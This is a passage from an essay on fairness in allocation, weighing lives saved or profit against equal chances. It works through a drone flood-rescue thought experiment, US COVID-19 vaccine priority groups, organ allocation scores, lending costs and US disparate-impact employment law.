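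Jain and colleagues give another reason for lotteries, which applies when the same people face many decisions. Suppose four employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all use the same ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If each holds its own lottery with equal odds, only 32% get none. This argument is stronger for jobs than for a single flood, where nobody gets a second chance.

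### Saving the greater number without adding up welfare

Contractualists hold that a rule must be justifiable to each person it affects individually, so they cannot argue for saving 500 people rather than 167 on the grounds that it produces more total welfare. But the philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have offered an argument for saving the greater number that does not add up welfare across people.

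Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or Bob, and tosses a coin. Then Carol joins Bob, so the rescuer can save either Ann alone or both Bob and Carol. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, Carol can object that her presence has made no difference. Ann's claim balances Bob's, so Carol's should break the tie. In the flood, a suburban flight would save one person and a city flight would save five. The person in the suburbs balances one person in the city, and the other four break the tie. By this argument, which applies to every flight, the whole fleet should go to the city.

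A defender of Taurek can reply that the coin toss does take Carol into account, since it gives her the same 50% chance as the others. An extra consideration also doesn't always break a tie. For example, someone torn between two careers is usually still torn when one employer adds $100 to the salary. This is a good reply to the claim that Carol must tip the balance. But a large enough salary would settle the choice of career, whereas Taurek thinks no number of people would settle the choice of whom to save, which is much harder to believe.

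Contractualists can also compare chances instead of deaths. Equal chances would lower each city resident's chance by 41.7 percentage points and raise each suburban resident's by 8.3. If the strength of a complaint depends on how much someone stands to lose, every city resident has a stronger complaint against equal chances than any suburban resident has against the rule that saves the most lives. If it depends on how badly placed someone would be, suburban residents have the stronger complaint, because a zero chance is worse than an 8.3% chance. This second view leads to full parity, since any other division of the flights gives the worse-placed group less than 8.3%.

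Comparing only gains and losses gives odd results when the groups differ in size. With 100 people in the suburbs, each flight there raises a suburban resident's chance by one percentage point and lowers a city resident's by half a point. Someone comparing only these amounts would send all 100 flights to the suburbs, saving 100 people and abandoning 1,000 in the city. A contractualist who compares chances therefore has to consider how well placed people already are as well as how much they would gain.

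### Is this levelling down?

With equal chances, far fewer people in the city survive, so one might object that the rule achieves equality by making one group worse off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that many fairness measures in machine learning do this, because the field defines fairness as a smaller gap between groups.

Equalising chances in the flood is not levelling down in the strict sense, because it saves 83 people in the suburbs who would otherwise have drowned. The remaining objection is that too many people in the city die as a result.

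Now suppose that the drones cannot reach the suburbs at all. The only way to equalise rescue rates would be to ground the fleet and let everyone drown. Nobody recommends this, but anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself seems to have to say that grounding the fleet would be better in one respect. Moderate egalitarians answer that levelling down would always be worse overall. Parfit (2012) finds this answer inadequate, because a moral theory can also be wrong about what counts in favour of an outcome. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues instead that egalitarians can resist the objection.

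Broome's theory has a version of the same problem. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as accepting that candidates with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly even if they all get nothing. A follower of Broome therefore needs a reason other than fairness to launch the drones.

The argument by Hertweck and colleagues can rest on what the rescue service owes to a person in the suburbs whom it could have saved, without treating inequality as bad in itself. If the drones cannot reach the suburbs, nobody there can complain that the service could have saved them, so there is no reason to ground the fleet. A service that pursues equal rates for their own sake cannot use this reasoning to justify keeping the drones flying.

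Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell would replace equal rates with a minimum rate for every group, which they call "levelling up". If the suburbs must have at least a 5% chance, the service reserves 50 flights for them. Capping the gap between the groups' chances at 20 percentage points gives the same division at first, but the results differ if better equipment lets each city flight save eight people instead of five. Under the minimum rate, the suburbs keep their 50 flights and the drones save 450 people in all. Under the cap, about 17 more flights have to move to the suburbs, and the total is only about 333. The choice between the two rules depends on whether one cares that green people have a decent chance or how their chance compares with other people's. Despite the name "levelling up", a minimum rate can lower the other group's chances. In the original example, the 5% minimum saves 200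 fewer people than sending every drone to the city.

### Group rates and individual chances

Drowning harms individuals, and a green person stranded on a roof is no safer because drones have rescued other green people. So it is fair to ask why anyone should equalise rescue rates between groups.

Broome's principle concerns each person's own chance, but statistical fairness criteria only equalise proportions across groups. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi raise this problem for the philosopher Sune Holm's attempt to base such criteria on Broome's theory. They discuss error rates, but the point also applies to selection rates. If the drones always rescue the 83 suburban residents nearest to their base, the suburbs' selection rate is 8.3%, but those 83 are certain to live and the other 917 have no chance.

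A decision maker who looks only at group rates can even narrow the gap without helping the people who have the complaint. Suppose instead that a tenth of the people stranded in the city are green and a tenth of those in the suburbs are orange. Sending every drone to the city saves 45% of orange people and 5% of green people. If the drones pick up all 100 green city residents first, the rates become 40% and 10%. The gap shrinks by ten percentage points and the same number of people are saved, but nobody in the suburbs has a better chance than before.

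In the flood, the more basic requirement is therefore that people with equal need have equal chances wherever they live. This fits the principle of equal prospects for equal claims, which Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. Group parity roughly approximates that requirement in the original example because the two groups live in different places, but it fails to do so where the groups mix.

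Counting the survivors from each group can still be a useful stand-in for measuring each person's chance of rescue, which nobody can observe. Binns, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle, since the same egalitarian reasons can support both. On this view, the conflict comes from applying fairness measures bluntly, and the remedy is to find the source of the unfairness. Here that means asking what happens to people in the suburbs, whichever group they belong to.

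Group rates may also matter because of how people interpret them. If rescuers pass over green people in every flood, green people may conclude that the authorities care less about them, even if no official does. Equal individual chances would not entirely prevent this harm, because a lottery that happened to leave only green people to drown could have the same effect. But it is hard to see how avoiding this harm could be worth 333 lives.

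### Where could a compromise stop?

Most of these positions support enforcing parity either fully or not at all. Under utilitarianism and the argument from Carol's tie-breaking claim, every drone should go to the city. Taurek's preference for equal chances supports full parity, at least where people know which area they live in, and so does the view that the worst-placed person has the strongest complaint. Partial enforcement makes sense only for someone who gives weight to both lives and fairness, as Broome and Hertweck et al. do.

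Even that is not enough to justify closing only part of the gap. Closing each point of the gap means saving 6.7 fewer lives, so someone who values every point equally should close the whole gap if a point is worth more than that to them, and none of it if a point is worth less. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends a view that can also lead to closing all of the gap or none of it. On this view, numbers count, but the value of tossing a coin may outweigh a small difference, such as that between 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001. If a city flight saved 1.1 people on average and a suburban flight saved one, equal chances would mean saving about 105 people instead of 110, and someone who held this view might accept that. If a city flight saved five times as many people as a suburban one, they might well send every drone to the city.

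A person who wants to stop part-way has to believe that closing each further point of the gap matters less than closing the one before. Broome's remark about having no chance at all gives this some support, because the first suburban flights give a chance to people who had none, while later ones raise chances that people already have. Suppose closing the first point is worth ten lives, and the value of each further point falls steadily to zero at full parity. The service should then send about 28 flights to the suburbs, the number at which closing the next point is worth as many lives as it loses. The drones would save 389 people, with chances of being saved of 36% in the city and 2.8% in the suburbs.

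A compromise can be a moral position even if no principle sets its exact stopping point. Critics will disagree and call the figure of ten lives arbitrary, but governments decide how much to spend on road safety, and health authorities decide how to share out vaccines and organs, without a principle that yields an exact figure. Welfare economists have formulas that choose a point, but someone still has to decide how much weight the formula gives to inequality. The objection is still useful as a warning, because a decision maker who cannot explain a figure may have chosen a convenient one.

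The first few flights raise a more serious worry. Sending ten drones to the suburbs gives each of the 1,000 people there a 1% chance of rescue but saves 40 fewer lives overall. Of those 1,000 people, 990 would still drown, and having had a 1% chance is probably worth little to them, though someone who thinks any chance is far better than none may find this worthwhile.

Others reject group parity as a target altogether. Utilitarians give it no value of its own, and people who care only about individual chances value it only as evidence about those chances. Narayanan (2025) makes a more practical objection in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people, and that we have to examine the organisation and the politics around it. In the flood, this would mean asking why there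 are only 100 flights and whether the suburbs have boats or an early warning.

More drones alone would not quickly remove the conflict, because each extra flight could also save five people in the city. The rule that saves the most people would send drones to the suburbs only after 200 flights had rescued everyone in the city. Boats might help the suburbs more if they could reach scattered houses more easily than drones can. If a boat trip saved as many people there as in the city, sending boats to the suburbs would narrow the gap in chances of rescue without reducing the number of people saved.

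## How have health authorities weighed lives saved against equal access?

Health authorities face a choice like the one in the flood whenever a vaccine or an organ is scarce. They rarely describe it as a choice between saving lives and equalizing selection rates, and most aim for something other than demographic parity, such as equal priority for people at equal risk. Two American cases are unusually well documented: the order in which people became eligible for COVID-19 vaccines, and the scores that rank patients for donor organs.

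### The vaccine order of December 2020

In late 2020, US planners expected the first weeks' supply of COVID-19 vaccine to cover only about 20 million people. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), was considering four overlapping groups for early vaccination: 21 million health care workers, 87 million other essential workers, more than 100 million adults with high-risk medical conditions, and 53 million people aged 65 or over.

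*The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Ethical Principles* (McClung, Chamberland and colleagues, 2020) sets out four principles for deciding who gets the vaccine first: maximise benefits and minimise harms, promote justice, mitigate health inequities, and promote transparency. Justice meant giving everyone an equal opportunity to get the vaccine, both within the first groups and later. Mitigating inequities meant reducing existing disparities in disease and death without creating new ones. Neither principle requires equal vaccination rates at any given time. McClung and colleagues warned that a programme that does not rank its goals will find it difficult to choose between groups, but they did not rank the four principles.

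There was a clear consensus that health care workers should go first. On 23 November, Dooling (2020), in *Phased Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines*, presented the committee work group's proposal for who should go next. CDC modellers had compared starting with people over 65, essential workers or high-risk adults. If the vaccine blocked infection, starting with the over-65s would prevent about 0.5% to 2% more deaths than either alternative, while starting with one of the younger groups would prevent 1% to 3% more infections. If the vaccine blocked only illness, starting with the over-65s would prevent 2% to 6.5% more deaths.

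The work group called these differences minimal and gave all three groups the same mark for science.

| | Essential workers | High-risk adults | People 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +++ | +++ | +++ |
| Implementation | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Ethics | +++ | + | + |

It therefore proposed vaccinating essential workers second, and the other two groups third. People over 65 had scored three pluses for maximising benefits, two for justice and one for mitigating inequities, but only one for ethics overall. Their inequities score was low partly because racial and ethnic minorities were under-represented in that age group.

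This was a poor way to weigh deaths against equity. Where vaccination prevents 100,000 deaths, preventing 2% to 6.5% more would save another 2,000 to 6,500 people. The work group gave the options the same mark for science despite this difference, then chose between them on ethics, so it never had to say how many more deaths it would accept for a fairer order.

The committee adopted a different order on 20 December, by 13 votes to 1. *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Updated Interim Recommendation* (Dooling, Marin and colleagues, 2020) lists the final phases.

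| Phase | Who became eligible | People added |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Health care workers and residents of long-term care facilities | 24 million |
| 1b | People aged 75 and over, and frontline essential workers | 49 million |
| 1c | People aged 65 to 74, younger people with high-risk conditions, and other essential workers | 129 million |

The committee had split older adults at age 75 and separated frontline workers from other essential workers. By then, COVID-19 had killed 719 of every 100,000 people aged 75 and over, against 188 of every 100,000 aged 65 to 74. Frontline workers, such as grocery staff, teachers and police officers, had to work on site and close to other people. Dooling and colleagues describe the result as a balance between preventing illness and death and keeping society running. They add that some groups of essential workers include many people from minorities hit hard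 by the disease. The committee set no target for vaccination rates by race.

Splitting the groups seems to have removed most of the conflict over deaths. *Modeling Strategies for the Allocation of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines in the United States* (2022), which describes the CDC's own model, reports that two strategies prevented the most deaths: vaccinating everyone over 65 after health care workers, or vaccinating essential workers together with people over 75. *Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy* uses a separate model to compare the CDC's order with 17.5 million alternatives. In that model, the CDC's order led to only 0.19% more deaths and about 4% more infections than the lowest achievable number of each.

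Other modellers disagreed about which group should come first. Mulberry, Tupper and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccine rollout strategies*, assumed that the vaccine also prevented infection and found that vaccinating essential workers early prevented more deaths than going by age. *Optimal SARS-CoV-2 vaccine allocation using real-time attack-rate estimates*, a study of Rhode Island and Massachusetts, favours giving more than 75% of doses to people over 70. Buckner, Chowell and Springborn (2021), in *Dynamic prioritization of COVID-19 vaccines when social distancing is limited*, considered age and essential work together, and older essential workers usually came first. Whether there was a trade-off between saving lives and equal access depended partly on how well the vaccine stopped transmission, which was still uncertain in December 2020.

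### Did putting older people first favour white Americans?

Parker, Persad and Peek (2022), in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, argue that the age cut-off of 75 broke the committee's own principle of mitigating inequities. About 10% of white Americans are 75 or older, compared with under 5% of people from minority groups, so the cut-off gave white people twice the access.

The reply is that older people from minorities were at especially high risk, so they had the most to gain from an early dose. McClung and colleagues noted that some minority groups had disproportionate rates of hospitalisation and death. The November slides left this out of the entry for the over-65s, but Dooling included it in the December meeting's slides. Parker and colleagues answer that the committee never showed the higher risk made up for the smaller numbers.

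Both sides can be right about their own figures because they count different things. Suppose a vaccine always prevents death and everyone aged 75 or over gets it. Suppose also that the minority group has half as many people that age as the majority group, but they face twice the risk of death.

| Per 100,000 people in each group | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| People who get the vaccine | 10,000 | 5,000 |
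| Deaths it prevents | 70 | 70 |
| Deaths among people under 75 | 38 | 105 |
| Share of the group's deaths it prevents | 65% | 40% |

The rule misses demographic parity by five percentage points. It saves the same number of lives per head in both groups, but it prevents a much smaller share of the minority group's deaths because more of those deaths happen before age 75.

None of these rows is enough to show that the rule is unfair. If every person over 75 were at greater risk than every younger person, more people would die if doses were moved to younger people, and those who waited would have had a weaker claim to a dose. The charge of unfairness is stronger if some younger people who waited were at greater risk than the older people who went ahead of them.

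### Vaccinating by place as well as age

Wrigley-Field, Kiang and colleagues (2021), in *Geographically targeted COVID-19 vaccination is more equitable and averts more deaths*, tested this with death certificates from California and Minnesota. They left out health care workers and residents of long-term care facilities, who already had priority, and used death rates in 2020 to estimate who was at risk. The share of deaths that occurred at age 75 or over differed greatly between groups.

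| Share of COVID-19 deaths at age 75 or over | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| White | 65% | 65% |
| Black | 40% | 33% |
| Latino | 35% | 27% |
| Asian | 61% | 32% |

Younger people from minority groups were often at greater risk of dying than older white people. Among Californians aged 65 to 69, the death rate was 158 per 100,000 overall but 57 for white people. Latinos over 55 had a rate above 158. States that opened vaccination to everyone over 65 therefore put many people at lower risk ahead of others at higher risk.

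Wrigley-Field and colleagues call a vaccination rule inequitable when lower-risk white people become eligible before higher-risk people from minority groups, or when lower-risk people in well-off areas become eligible before higher-risk people in deprived ones. Their standard is equal priority for equal risk, not demographic parity. If risk depended only on age, an age-based rule would meet that standard even though it vaccinated a larger share of white people at first.

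Giving priority by race as well as age would have matched doses to risk better, but it faced legal and political obstacles. Wrigley-Field and colleagues therefore tested using place instead of race. In one comparison, they kept the age rule and added younger people who lived in types of area where their age group's death rate was higher than that of the youngest group already eligible. This raised the average death rate among eligible people, and so the number of deaths each dose could be expected to prevent. They estimated the improvement at 3% to 9%, which is modest because the added groups were small. Racial equity improved in Minnesota but barely changed in California.

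Lowering the minimum age only in high-mortality areas had a larger advantage over lowering it for everyone, which some states did partly for racial equity. The researchers compared the two policies first when people aged 70 to 74 were getting the vaccine, then when those aged 55 to 59 were.

| Deaths per 100,000 eligible people | Lower age everywhere | Lower age in high-mortality areas |
|---|---|---|
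| California, early | 145 | 222 |
| Minnesota, early | 95 | 179 |
| California, late | 49 | 73 |
| Minnesota, late | 23 | 33 |

Targeting by place reached people whose risk was 42% to 88% higher. In Minnesota, it also raised the minority share of eligible people from 8% to 11% early on and from 14% to 18% later, but in California that share hardly changed.

These results are good evidence that states could have improved on the age rule in both respects, but they do not show that more targeting always helps. Wrigley-Field and colleagues also considered offering vaccines to all adults in California's worst-hit census tracts, which are small statistical areas, alongside everyone aged 65 to 69. If this brought in only younger residents, it improved the match between doses and risk up to about 220 tracts and worsened it after that. With 500 tracts, the average death rate among the people reached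 fell from 158 to 145 per 100,000. If the plan also raised uptake among the tracts' oldest residents by half, the rate rose to 185 instead. Targeting deprived areas could therefore save more or fewer lives than the age rule, depending on whether the state also did door-to-door outreach to older residents.

The study leaves out transmission, so it misses any lives saved because younger people stopped infecting older ones. It also uses deaths in 2020 as a guide to later risk, so a small tract that had one bad outbreak may look more dangerous than it would have been in 2021.

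Better information about individuals could save more lives than prioritizing people by place. *Development of COVIDVax Model to Estimate the Risk of SARS-CoV-2–Related Death* describes a risk score for US veterans. The 10% with the highest scores included 54% of those who later died of COVID-19, while the oldest 10% included 29%. The researchers also estimated that, by the time half of the veterans had been vaccinated, using the score would have led to markedly fewer deaths than following ACIP's phases. These figures do not measure gaps between groups, so they do not show whether using the score would also have been more equal.

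### Access on paper and in practice

Parker and colleagues welcome the decision by the federal government and most states, made partly for equity, to ignore the cut-off at 75 and start at 65. Wrigley-Field and colleagues are much more critical of the cut-off at 65. The two assessments are more compatible than they seem, because the effect of the lower cut-off depends on supply. According to Parker and colleagues, more than half of the doses distributed were sitting in freezers in January 2021, partly because hospitals were holding them for a very broadly defined group of health care workers. Giving an unused dose to a 66-year-old takes nothing from anyone else, but once doses run short, that person competes with people at greater risk.

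ACIP also said little about who should go first within a phase, though its phases contained up to 129 million people. Many health departments gave out appointments first come, first served, which favoured people with time to spare and a good internet connection and left equally eligible people with quite unequal chances. Parker and colleagues proposed enrolling people automatically, holding lotteries and contacting the winners by phone or in person. In the terms used for the flood, a lottery equalises individual chances within a phase, and it need not delay anyone at higher risk if the phases are well drawn.

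They also criticise ACIP for leaving out a proposal from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to reserve 10% of vaccines for highly vulnerable areas. Such a reserve partially enforces parity by guaranteeing disadvantaged areas a minimum supply without requiring equal vaccination rates, and the planner can see in advance how many doses it diverts. Whether it leads to more deaths depends on the risk in those areas and on who there gets the doses, as in the example of the tracts.

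### Published weights for donor lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US rules for allocating donated organs, makes the trade-off more openly. Its older rules sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries, for instance by distance from the donor. OPTN (2021) said that lungs would be the first organ to move to continuous distribution, which gives each patient a single score. The lung system took effect in 2023. Patients earn points for several factors, and the one with the highest total gets the first offer. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the maximum points for each factor, including a change made in 2026.

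| Part of the score | Original weight | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over a year on the waiting list) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Benefit (expected survival over five years after a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology (blood type, immune sensitivity and height) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Access (children and former living donors) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Efficiency (distance between donor and patient) | 10 | 15 |

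The points for biology are the closest thing here to a parity rule. Patients who are short, or whose immune systems would reject most donors' lungs, can accept few of the available organs. Extra points bring their chance of a transplant closer to that of equally ill patients who are easier to match. The aim is equal access for equal need, and patients get no points for their race.

Like the penalty in the lending example, these points do not specify how large a gap may remain. In a public comment on the policy, the transplant professional Neeraj Sinha wrote that patients with blood type O still waited longer than others, despite a correction in September 2023. A network that wanted to guarantee equal chances would have to keep adjusting the points until the gap closed.

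The weights also let anyone calculate how much age counts relative to urgency. Being under 18 earned 20 points in the original score, equal to 80% of the difference between the least and most urgent patients. People may think that is too much or too little, but they can see the size of the trade-off, which they could not do with ACIP's plus signs.

Valapour and co-authors report that the network chose the weights through several rounds of revealed preference analysis, which infers weights from how people or existing rules rank patients. The analyses produced weights of 15% for biology and 20% for patient access, although the official table lists patient access at 25%. The method can reveal the priorities behind a ranking but cannot justify them. If the old rules undervalued short patients, weights inferred from those rules would undervalue them too.

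The network has since changed the weights because, after 2023, more lungs were going to patients out of sequence, bypassing people at the top of the list. In November 2025 the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure (OPTN, 2025). Modelling for its lung committee suggested that going above 15% would increase deaths on the waiting list. At 15%, with a new distance scale, lungs would travel less far and most of the harm to children and patients with blood type O would disappear, although short patients would remain vulnerable.

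Because the other weights all shrank in proportion, a child's points are still worth 80% of the urgency scale, but the full range of points for distance rose from 40% of that scale to 64%. Lung programme directors from California and Washington objected that this would worsen the geographic disparities that the 2023 system was meant to reduce. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, complained that the board had acted despite unanimous opposition from its own lung experts and without first asking for public comment. The committee's members were all uncomfortable with acting, partly because out-of-sequence transplants were already falling. But they backed this version, by nine votes with three abstentions, as the most responsible one if the board insisted on acting.

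The board's worry was reasonable, since a fair ranking does little good if hospitals and organ agencies skip it. But the evidence that the change was needed was thin, and there is little evidence yet of its effects. The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and expires after a year unless the board renews or replaces it. In June, OPTN (2026) reported that public dashboards showing out-of-sequence transplants for each organ were still under development.

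### Waiting time for a kidney

In November 2025, continuous distribution for other organs was on hold, and the same board discussed whether to resume work on it. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, had just described a way to design such a score for kidneys. They note that the tools for designing allocation rules have advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995.

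Reformers have tried to make kidney allocation fairer by changing how it counts waiting time. Waiting time once began only when a patient joined the transplant list, which penalised anyone whose doctors were slow to mention a transplant. An earlier reform, described in Dialysis Patient Citizens' *OPTN/UNOS approves new deceased donor kidney allocation policy*, counted it from the start of dialysis instead, so patients on dialysis no longer lost waiting time by registering late.

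After removing race from the calculation of kidney function, OPTN required transplant programmes in 2023 to apply for corrected waiting times for Black candidates whose waiting time a race-based equation had delayed. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and patients not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time once the estimate falls to 20 or below. The old equation, which was widely used, raised the estimate by about 16% for Black patients. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 was therefore recorded at about 21 and could not yet accumulate waiting time, while a white patient with the same blood test result, age and sex could.

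This correction remedies measurement bias by starting waiting time at the same level of kidney function for Black and white candidates. It does not reduce any remaining gap in transplant rates caused by donor matching or late referral. Nobody had to decide how many lives a narrower gap is worth, because the old waiting times were wrong by the system's own standard.

The wait time correction appears to have raised kidney transplant rates among Black patients, according to a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reported in HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026). The study was quasi-experimental, so something else that changed around 2023 could explain part of the rise. Higher transplant rates also don't necessarily mean fewer deaths, because the correction adds no kidneys, and moving one candidate up the list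 makes others wait longer. The effect on total deaths depends on how ill each candidate is and how long the kidney lasts in the recipient.

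## How far may a company's profit count against parity, in ethics and in law?

A health authority that narrows a gap in access may save fewer lives, while a company that does so usually loses money. How much that loss matters morally depends on what the money represents. The "business interests" that Hertweck and colleagues mention can mean the value customers get from a service, the firm's ability to keep offering it, or the owners' private gain.

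### What profit can stand for

Profit is often a sign that customers benefit. A lender profits when a borrower repays a loan, and a borrower who repays has usually gained from the loan too. Turning down a likely defaulter may protect that person's credit record as well as the lender's money.

Profit is only indirect evidence of customers' welfare, and it can mislead. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a borrower with a 75% chance of repaying would benefit on average from a loan on which the bank expects to lose money. A lender can also profit from borrowers it harms, for instance by charging late fees. A firm that wants to weigh customers' interests against parity should therefore estimate those interests directly, and not count the same benefit again as profit.

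A firm also needs money to stay open, since a lender that closes helps neither group. In the worked lending example, 10,000 applicants bring in about $1.81 million before overheads, and full parity costs about $35,000. If overheads are $1.5 million, the lender can easily pay for full parity. If they are $1.8 million, full parity turns a profit of $12,500 into a loss of $22,000. That lender could close 7.5 points of its 12.5-point gap before it stopped breaking even. (Overheads here should include the return that investors need to keep their money in the firm.)

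A lender's need to stay in business limits how much of the gap it should close. This need gives the lender no reason to keep the part of the gap that it can afford to close, but a very strong reason not to go further. Outsiders can check the lender's claim that it has reached this limit against its accounts.

Whatever the firm earns beyond that is private gain. It still matters, because it goes to people, some of them pensioners. But a shareholder who loses a few dollars of dividends has a much weaker complaint than an applicant who is denied a loan.

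### Who pays, and who should?

If the lender raises its charges to recover the $35,000, each of its roughly 4,440 borrowers pays about $8 more, including those in group b. Otherwise, its owners bear the loss. In both cases, some applicants in group a lose their loans unless the lender leaves that group's cut-off unchanged.

If only one lender lowers its cut-off for group b, it may lose more than it would predict from its records. People refused by other lenders will apply to it, so it will have more applicants in the range where it loses money. A duty on every lender would remove that problem, which is a good argument for imposing the duty by law instead of leaving it to each lender's conscience.

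Who should pay depends partly on why the gap exists. If the bank's own records understate group b's chances of repaying, the bank should correct them at its own expense, and it may well earn more as a result. If bad schools left group b poorer, the bank did not cause the gap. Making it pay is then somewhat arbitrary, because a bank that serves a poor neighbourhood would pay a lot while one whose applicants come from equally prosperous groups would pay nothing. The bank in the poor neighbourhood could also save money by closing its branches there, since parity counts only people who apply.

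A government could instead pay the lender about $62,500 to compensate it for lowering group b's cut-off until both groups have a 50% approval rate. Nobody in group a would lose a loan, and taxpayers, who share responsibility for the schools, would bear the cost.

The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that a manager who spends shareholders' money on social goals is in effect taxing them without having been elected. The objection is reasonable against a manager who closes a gap at any price without asking the owners. It is much weaker against a law that requires parity, because elected legislators made that decision. Governments already make businesses pay for wheelchair ramps and safe machinery. The objection also doesn't show that a firm owes nothing until legislators act, particularly when the cost is 1.9% of its profit and no public subsidy is available.

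### Should profit count at all?

One can argue that a company's profit should not count against parity, because fair treatment should not depend on whether it is profitable. A restaurant that turns away Black diners because white customers will pay more cannot defend itself by showing that the policy makes money. If unequal approval rates wrong the members of group b, the company's profit does not reduce that wrong. A practical worry is also that the company estimating the cost of parity benefits from a high estimate.

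The opposing argument is that a parity gap is often not a wrong of that kind. A lender that applies one accurate cut-off to everyone turns nobody away for belonging to group b. If it enforces parity for the sake of integration or compensation, it is pursuing a good result, so it has to ask what else the money could do. A firm that gave profit no weight would have to spend any amount it could afford to close the last hundredth of a point of the gap.

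The first argument seems right about gaps caused by prejudice or careless measurement, and the second seems right about most others. Even for those other gaps, the firm's profit deserves only a small weight. It can justify refusing to spend a large sum to narrow a gap slightly, but not keeping a large gap that the firm could cheaply reduce.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

In American law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a power company that required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that they were unlawful even if the company had not meant to discriminate,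 because the Act aimed to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment". Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability.

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, an employer that hires 50% of the men who apply should hire at least 40% of the women who apply. Hertweck and colleagues describe this as demographic parity with some leeway. The rule enforces parity only partially, and its ratio is fixed regardless of how much a company would lose by meeting it. The lender in the worked example could meet it by giving up 0.1% of its utility, while the employer in the hiring example could not meet it even by dropping its best test.

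Strictly, a ratio below four fifths only prompts further questions. An employer below it can keep a test it can justify, and one above it can still lose in court if the difference is statistically and practically significant. With few applicants, the ratio can mean very little. If an employer hires three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would bring it to 1. Many people still treat the rule as a target. Hertweck and colleagues cite a finding by Raghavan and others that vendors of hiring software build it in as a hard constraint.

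### Business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives

A disparate-impact case has three steps, which the National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) sets out for workers. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example because it predicts who will perform well. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that would meet the employer's needs with a smaller disparity.

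The Supreme Court and Congress have disagreed over who must prove the second step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court held that employers only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and that workers then had to prove the reason inadequate. Congress put the burden of proof back on employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but it did not define "job related" or "business necessity", so courts have had to decide how strong a reason an employer needs.

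How much parity the third step requires depends on how well the alternative has to work. In the earlier hiring example, an employer using the weights that best predict performance hires 20% of group a and 4.0% of group b. Weighting its test and interview equally would raise the share of group b hired to about 4.5% and lose 0.6% of the performance gain from selection. The employer should switch if an alternative only has to work about as well, but can keep its weights if the alternative has to work exactly as well.

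On either reading, the law makes employers accept improvements in parity that cost them little or nothing. It does not set an amount of profit that they must give up for each further improvement. An employer with a valid test and no good alternative may lawfully hire one group at a fifth of the other's rate. The size of the gap that the law allows therefore depends on which selection methods exist, not on how much the gap matters.

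### The General Aptitude Test Battery

For about a decade, the US government enforced something close to full parity in a test for jobseekers. The Labor Department's Employment Service gave them the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of ability tests, before referring them to employers. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993) recounts that from 1981 the service used the tests for more occupations and experimented with scoring people within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. It referred the highest scorers in each group, even if people in another group had scored higher. A Black applicant who did better than 80% of Black applicants ranked level with a white applicant who did better than 80% of the third group.

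A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the practice in its 1989 report *Fairness in Employment Testing*. It found that the scores predicted job performance only modestly, with an average correlation of about 0.3. It also found no adequate basis for supporters' claims that wider use of the test would add billions of dollars to national output, partly because most workers turned down by one employer go to work for another.

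The committee recommended that the service keep adjusting the scores because a weak test makes many mistakes, which fall more heavily on able people in the lower-scoring group. It wanted able minority and able majority applicants to have roughly the same chance of a referral. It also wanted employers to see a second, unadjusted figure for each person's chance of performing better than average.

In an invented example, group b makes up a fifth of applicants and scores one standard deviation lower than group a on average. Test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with performance in each group, the same score predicts the same performance in both, and the service refers 20% of all applicants. "Good workers" in the table are people who would perform one standard deviation better than group a's average.

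| | One ranking for everyone | Separate ranking in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Group a referred | 24% | 20% |
| Group b referred | 4% | 20% |
| Good workers in group a referred | 33% | 29% |
| Good workers in group b referred | 8% | 32% |
| Performance gain from testing lost | none | 6% |

When both groups are ranked together, a good worker in group a is four times as likely to get a referral as an equally good worker in group b. Ranking the groups separately almost removes that difference and keeps 94% of what the test adds. The committee is therefore arguing for equal chances for equally able people, and parity serves that aim only because the test is weak. With a perfect test, a single ranking would treat equally good workers alike, and separate rankings would favour group b.

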